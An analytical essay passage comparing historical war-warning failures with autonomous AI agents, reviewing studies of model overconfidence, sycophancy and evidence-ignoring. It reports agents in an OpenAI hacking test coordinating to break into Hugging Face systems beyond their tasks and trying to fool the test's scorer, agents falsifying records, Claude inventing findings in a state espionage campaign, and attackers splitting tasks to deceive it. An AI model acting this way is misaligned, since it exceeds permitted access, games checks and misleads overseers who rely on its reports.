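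Six days into the war, Mossad officials received a warning that Egypt was preparing another offensive. They bypassed the normal channels to reach their chief, who was meeting with Meir's closest advisers. Israel had time to prepare, and its army repelled the attack. The government had missed the first warning but acted on this one within hours, though by then it no longer doubted that Egypt was willing to fight.

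### Ukraine in 2022

For months before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, American and British officials publicly warned that it might. Collection, analysis and delivery worked well. Several European governments saw the same Russian troops but doubted that President Vladimir Putin would order a full invasion.

President Volodymyr Zelensky played down the danger in public and complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He did not order general mobilisation until the invasion had begun. His behaviour looks a little like Stalin's, but Ukrainian forces moved many of their aircraft and air defence units shortly before the first missiles struck. Moving these units was much less disruptive than mobilising the country, so it made sense to do it on weaker evidence.

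The warning did not prevent the war, because Putin attacked even though he had lost strategic surprise. It helped Ukraine survive the first days, though the defenders' skill and Russia's poor planning probably mattered at least as much.

### Israel in 2023

Hamas attacked southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. The Israeli military had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for such an attack more than a year earlier, but officers judged that it was beyond Hamas's ability. Domestic Preparedness, an American publication on emergency planning, discusses the attack as a possible failure to connect the dots, which is a poor description because the military already had the plan.

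In an inquiry published in February 2025, the Israeli army concluded that it had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. Analysts had a document that described the attack but not its date, and they interpreted it to fit their existing view of Hamas. This case supports the theory of disbelief better than Pearl Harbor does.

The night before the attack, Israeli officers noticed unusual activity in Gaza. Senior commanders discussed it, found innocent explanations, and decided not to put the border forces on full alert. This was also a bad decision, because waking the troops for a few hours would have been justified even if the commanders weren't convinced that Hamas was coming.

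## Whether an AI acting on its own findings would avoid the problem

In 2023, Israeli commanders discussed the warning signs from Gaza and decided to wait. An AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, could in principle steal a secret, interpret it and respond without consulting anyone. If warnings fail because leaders don't believe them, taking leaders out of the decision appears to solve the problem.

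### The case for an agent that acts alone

Suppose the baker gives an AI agent control of the microphones and locks at his shop. The agent hears the two men planning Friday's break-in and bolts the back door. Nobody has to carry a message or decide whether the nephew is reliable.

An AI acting on its own findings would have prevented several of the failures of 1941. Marshall's telegram was still on its way to Short when the bombs fell, and the Ward's report took 42 minutes to reach Kimmel. An AI has no career or family to protect, so it would lack Golikov's reasons for softening bad news. It could also read far more than people can and compare messages that the readers of MAGIC never saw side by side.

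Outerbridge, the captain of the Ward, was in a position close to that of an AI acting on its own findings. He saw the submarine himself, and his standing orders let him open fire without asking anyone. He was right, and nobody else in Hawaii responded as quickly that morning.

But shortening the chain helps less than one might expect. If each of the seven steps independently works nine times out of ten, removing the delivery and belief steps raises the chance that the whole chain works from 48 to 59 percent.

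### What happens to each step

| Step | What an autonomous agent changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | It can search more material, faster | The secret may be out of reach or not yet exist |
| Decoding or translation | Backlogs shrink | An unsolved code stays unreadable |
| Analysis | One agent can compare all the reports | Evidence may be ambiguous or planted, and the agent has its own assumptions |
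| Delivery | It disappears if the agent that finds the secret also acts on it | It returns when several agents divide the work |
| Belief | There is no superior to persuade | The agent must still decide how much its finding is worth |
| Decision | It takes seconds | The agent may choose a useless or dangerous measure |
| Execution | Software can act at once | Moving aircraft or soldiers requires control over them |

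Of the fifteen warnings compared earlier, an AI agent with full control would clearly have acted on the two that were not delivered in time. It could have done little with the report of Hitler's order in December 1940, because the source had never seen the order. It might have sent MacArthur's bombers to Mindanao sooner, but only if it had chosen the right response. The three warnings that were delivered but not believed, all sent to Moscow, are harder to judge.

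### Stalin as his own analyst

Stalin read raw reports, judged them himself and could order almost anything without a superior's approval, yet he dismissed some of the best evidence he had. Being both analyst and decision-maker did not make him believe that evidence, because he still had to change his mind to accept it.

A defender of the autonomous agent could answer that Stalin never collected intelligence himself. He had to judge an air force officer in Berlin whom he had never met, whereas an agent that copied a file from an enemy computer could identify where the file came from. This is a real advantage, and it would have helped with Churchill's message, which hid that its information came from German orders.

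A stolen document can be authentic and still mislead the person who steals it. The German High Command misled its own attaché in Moscow about the troops on the border, so a spy who stole its message to him would have had an authentic message containing false information. Schulze-Boysen worked inside the Air Ministry and still passed on the false story of an ultimatum. If he had commanded the Red Army, he might have waited for the ultimatum too, although by 17 June he was also warning that an attack could come at any time.

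An agent acting on its own findings therefore still needs something that functions like belief. Researchers can test for this without settling whether a machine can literally believe anything, by checking whether the agent's answers and actions change by the right amount when the evidence changes. They have run such tests on language models, the text-producing AI systems behind most current agents.

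### Whether AI models follow the evidence

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built 1,000 small collections of invented documents and had ten models search them for answers that the researchers knew in advance. In one test, the first page of results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral document, and the researchers changed only their order. Putting the misleading document first made nine of the models 7.6 to 66 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer. The result for the tenth was uncertain because some responses were missing.

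The models failed in different ways. MiniMax M2.5, from a Chinese company, gave the wrong answer in 66 percent of the runs in which it had opened the correct document. Opus 5, from the American company Anthropic, made no such mistake in 58 runs, but it often answered without opening the correct document.

When the researchers supplied all the evidence in full at the start, they detected an effect of order in only one model. This is a concern for autonomous agents, which collect their own evidence and so choose what to read and when to stop. The comparison is not exact, since the searching models saw short extracts and could make only three searches or openings, while a real agent would be allowed many more. Still, an opponent planting a false story would have good reason to make sure the agent found it first.

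Xiao and Yu also gave models a record of ten fruitless searches to see whether they would change direction. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 23.5 percent of runs, compared with 87 percent after an equally long record of neutral searches. The drop was smaller for seven other models, ranging from 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points.

Changing an answer in the right direction is not enough, because the size of the change matters too. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with a coin of unknown bias. After k heads in n tosses, an observer who began with no preference should give heads on the next toss a probability of

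(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

One head in two coin tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50 percent chance of heads. If the next toss is heads, the first estimate rises to 60 percent but the second only to about 51 percent, because the second rests on more evidence. Similarly, two intelligence chiefs could both put the chance of war at 50 percent, one after hearing a rumour and the other after months of watching railways. Their estimates would differ only once a new report arrived, which would change the first chief's estimate more.

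Li and colleagues gave nine models the results of 64 tosses, either as a full record or as a summary of the counts, and then added new tosses to see how far the models' estimates moved. A consistent observer would give the old evidence the weight of 64 tosses in either form. The models gave it the weight of between 20 and 53 tosses when they saw the full record, and between 9 and 151 when they saw the summary. The largest models did no better than the smallest.

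A simple remedy was to write out the counts first in a reasoning step, which made the old evidence worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. But the answer then followed the written count even if it was wrong. An agent that reasoned this way from Golikov's inflated total of German divisions could have reached the wrong conclusion very consistently.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, 2026) also found that models generally violated Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, but improved drastically when they could reason step by step and run computer code. This is the most encouraging result for an autonomous agent. But to apply the rule, a person or an AI must first estimate how likely each report would be if Germany meant to attack and how likely it would be if Germany was bluffing, and much of the dispute in 1941 was over those estimates.

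Prior knowledge can also compete with new evidence. In Zhang and Li (2026), *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, AI agents answered 18 biology questions from data files the researchers had edited. Some edits removed the evidence for the correct answer, and others reversed it so that it supported a different one. Agents running Anthropic's Claude models were 95 percent accurate with the original data and 83 percent accurate with no data, so they often did not need the evidence to answer correctly.

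In one run, researchers asked an agent which gene identifies a certain type of cell after deleting that gene from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing and named it anyway. When the evidence was removed, agents said in only 35 percent of runs that the data could not decide the question, and in 84 percent of those runs they still gave the original answer. When the evidence pointed the other way, agents followed it in 61 percent of runs and kept the original answer in 30 percent.

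Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless labels in ten of the tasks, and the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58 to 93 percent. The agents could evidently analyse the data, so their prior knowledge of the genes had probably interfered.

Keeping an old answer is sometimes sensible. A biologist who saw data contradicting decades of research might suspect the data first, and Stalin had reason to suspect some of his reports. But most of the agents that kept the original answer never mentioned a contradiction. An agent monitoring a border would be dangerous if it noticed enemy tanks and kept forecasting peace without mentioning the contradiction.

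*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) presented models with evidence for and against a defendant. It reports that large models came fairly close to following Bayes' rule, but that weak evidence arriving after strong evidence sharply reduced the chance of conviction. If the same thing happened with intelligence, a few weak rumours arriving after a good report could undo its effect. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models updated less accurately as a game went on, which is a concern when warnings build up over months.

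The largest of these studies, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), examined more than 25,000 runs by agents based on the older models GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the reasoning records and revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the reasoning in all these records, including its own, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

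None of these experiments involved a government trying to deceive an agent over several months. Their questions had definite answers, and most of their evidence was short or tidy. Real intelligence reports are messier, which probably makes revising a belief harder, but an agent doing this work would have more time and better tools.

### Forecasts and overconfidence

To act before an enemy does, an agent must both understand the present and forecast what will happen. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) tested seven models on both. Larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from a series of clues, but this did not reliably make them better at predicting outcomes. The models were small by current standards, so the result is only weak evidence about the best systems. Wars between major powers are also rare, so there are few cases for measuring how well any human or AI predicts them.

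An agent also needs to predict whether its own plan will work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave agents 100 software problems to fix. A second agent running the same model then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
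| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Suppose an operation makes sense only if it has at least an even chance of success. An agent that applied this threshold but relied on these average estimates would go ahead every time, although the real chance was never much better than one in three.

Asking several models does not necessarily help. Before work began, the three models agreed in 87 percent of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right. Models with the same bias can agree without providing independent confirmation, just as diplomats can when they repeat the same rumour.

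When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for faults, the share of failed repairs that it confidently approved fell from 72 to 45 percent. But the instruction lowered the OpenAI model's estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so the model became less confident without getting better at telling them apart.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found similar overconfidence in agents using GPT-5.1, whose stated confidence exceeded their success rate on all five sets of tasks. Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, and a failed software repair is different from a failed military operation. The studies are good evidence that an agent's stated confidence needs testing, but they don't measure how overconfident the newest agents are.

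### Agents that acted on what they found

In July 2026, AI agents taking a test of hacking skills at OpenAI acted on shared information without human approval and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

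Information travelled quickly among the agents. When one found a promising approach and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work to join them. Their recorded reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The missing superior in this case was someone who should have told them to stop, whereas supporters of autonomous agents usually imagine a Stalin who would reject a true warning.

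The agents were trying to fool the program that scored the test, and they shared a false belief that it would check whether they had obtained their answers in the approved way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up that check. Hundreds of agents worked for days to get around it, much as Stalin waited for an ultimatum that Hitler never planned to send. They had taken the idea from the same published description of the test and repeated it to one another, so having many agents did not protect them from the mistake.

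This case is strong evidence that agents can coordinate and act on a mistaken idea. It is weaker evidence of how well they would judge an enemy's intentions, because they were pursuing a test score and many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. The investigation was also limited, because OpenAI defined its scope and METR had so much material that it relied heavily on AI analysts it describes as often unreliable. The agents had created false entries in about 7 percent of their records. These entries were all small in scale, as far as METR could tell.

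Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an earlier case of actual espionage, an operation against roughly 30 organisations that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The spies used Claude to break into computers, collect data and sort it by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

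Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The spies therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The estimate of 80 to 90 percent comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that it has met with scepticism. Even if accurate, the estimate measures the amount of work, not the importance of the decisions. Anthropic's admission that Claude invented findings is more credible, since the company had little reason to make that up.

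The operators deceived Claude as well as their targets. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless. An agent that sees only part of an operation can easily misjudge the whole. The junior American analysts who did not know that MAGIC existed had a similar handicap.

False findings of this kind are fairly easy to catch, because trying to log in shows whether stolen login details work. But nobody could test a report that Germany would invade on 22 June until that day came. The campaign is therefore better evidence that an AI can steal secrets than that anyone should trust it to act on a warning of war.

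### Acting on a false finding

A slow chain of officials stops false warnings as well as true ones. Soviet sources predicted that war would begin in March, then on 15 June, then on 20 June. An AI with Stalin's powers that fully trusted each report would have put the country on a war footing several times before the real attack. If it had chosen the General Staff's proposal for a first strike, it would have started the war itself.

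Whether a person should check an agent's findings depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how long the check would take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the findings are right nine times out of ten and that acting on a correct one gains 10 units. A reviewer catches four out of five false findings but also blocks one in ten true ones, and the delay reduces the gain from 10 units to 8, or to 4 if the review is slow. The table gives the average result per finding.

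| Situation | The agent acts at once | A person checks first |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong action costs 50, quick review | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| A wrong action costs 50, slow review | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| A wrong action costs 1, quick review | 8.9 | 6.5 |

The agent should act alone if a mistake would do little harm or if a review would take too long. Spreading out parked aircraft qualifies, but a first strike meets neither condition. The Ward's attack also qualified, since Outerbridge's orders limited him to one kind of target in one area.

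These results also depend on the agent being as accurate as its owner thinks. If only eight in ten of its findings were right and each mistake lost 50 units, acting at once would lose 2 units on average, while a quick review would still gain 3.8.

Having another AI review the findings would not automatically prevent the problem. Zhang and Li reversed the data given to the biology agents, then asked AI judges to grade the agents against the original answers. About nine times out of ten, the judges gave a higher score to an agent that ignored the change than to one that followed it, much as an official who is sure Hitler will not attack marks down any report to the contrary. When the researchers instead asked the judges to grade whether each answer rested on the data, more than 70 percent of the time they favoured the agent that followed the evidence.

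### An AI that advises people

It is more cautious to let the AI advise and leave the decision to a person. But a leader who doesn't believe the AI can still ignore its warnings. The leader can also influence the advice without meaning to.

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer, admit to being unsure and ask the model to check. This remark cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points, mainly because the model became less likely to find the documents that contradicted the user. The remark had no detectable effect on Opus 5. Three other models found and opened contrary documents almost as often as before but still became less accurate.

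GPT-5.6 Sol had none of Golikov's fear, yet its answers moved toward the user's opinion in much the same way. The experiment cannot show whether the model was deferring to the user or had just searched for the name the user mentioned. A national leader would express his views more often and more forcefully than the imaginary user did, so the effect on a model with this weakness would probably be larger.

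Telling a model to search for evidence against its leading theory raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 points for GLM-5. The same instruction lowered accuracy by 10.5 points for MiniMax M2.5, even though the model opened more of the contrary evidence. A government would have to test such an instruction on its own system before relying on it.

People may also trust an adviser too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people who had seen a forecasting program make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. Logg, Minson and Moore found in 2019 that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice they thought came from a program, while national security professionals relied on such advice less and made poorer forecasts as a result. These experiments predate current AI models, which may well affect people differently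 because they are fluent and can explain themselves.

Such trust is particularly hard to maintain when a system warns of war, because even a good system can give far more false alarms than correct warnings. Its users will see it make mistakes for years before they see it get something right. Stalin lost patience after a few months in which predicted invasion dates passed without an attack.

It is also easy to trust an AI adviser too much, because it can read more than any person has time to check. In one example Anthropic gives from the espionage campaign, Claude extracted and sorted data for two to six hours, and a human operator reviewed the results in five to twenty minutes. A reviewer with so little time has to accept most of what the adviser reports.

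An adviser could help by reporting how well the evidence supports its answer. In Zhang and Li's experiment, agents that followed reversed data claimed full support for their answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for agents that ignored the data. When agents were allowed to answer that the data were insufficient, they gave answers whose evidence had disappeared less than half as often.

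People would still choose what an AI adviser could report and how to reward it. Engineers training an AI for Stalin would have feared arrest even if the AI did not, and they could have made themselves safer by training it to predict that Germany would not attack until Britain was defeated.
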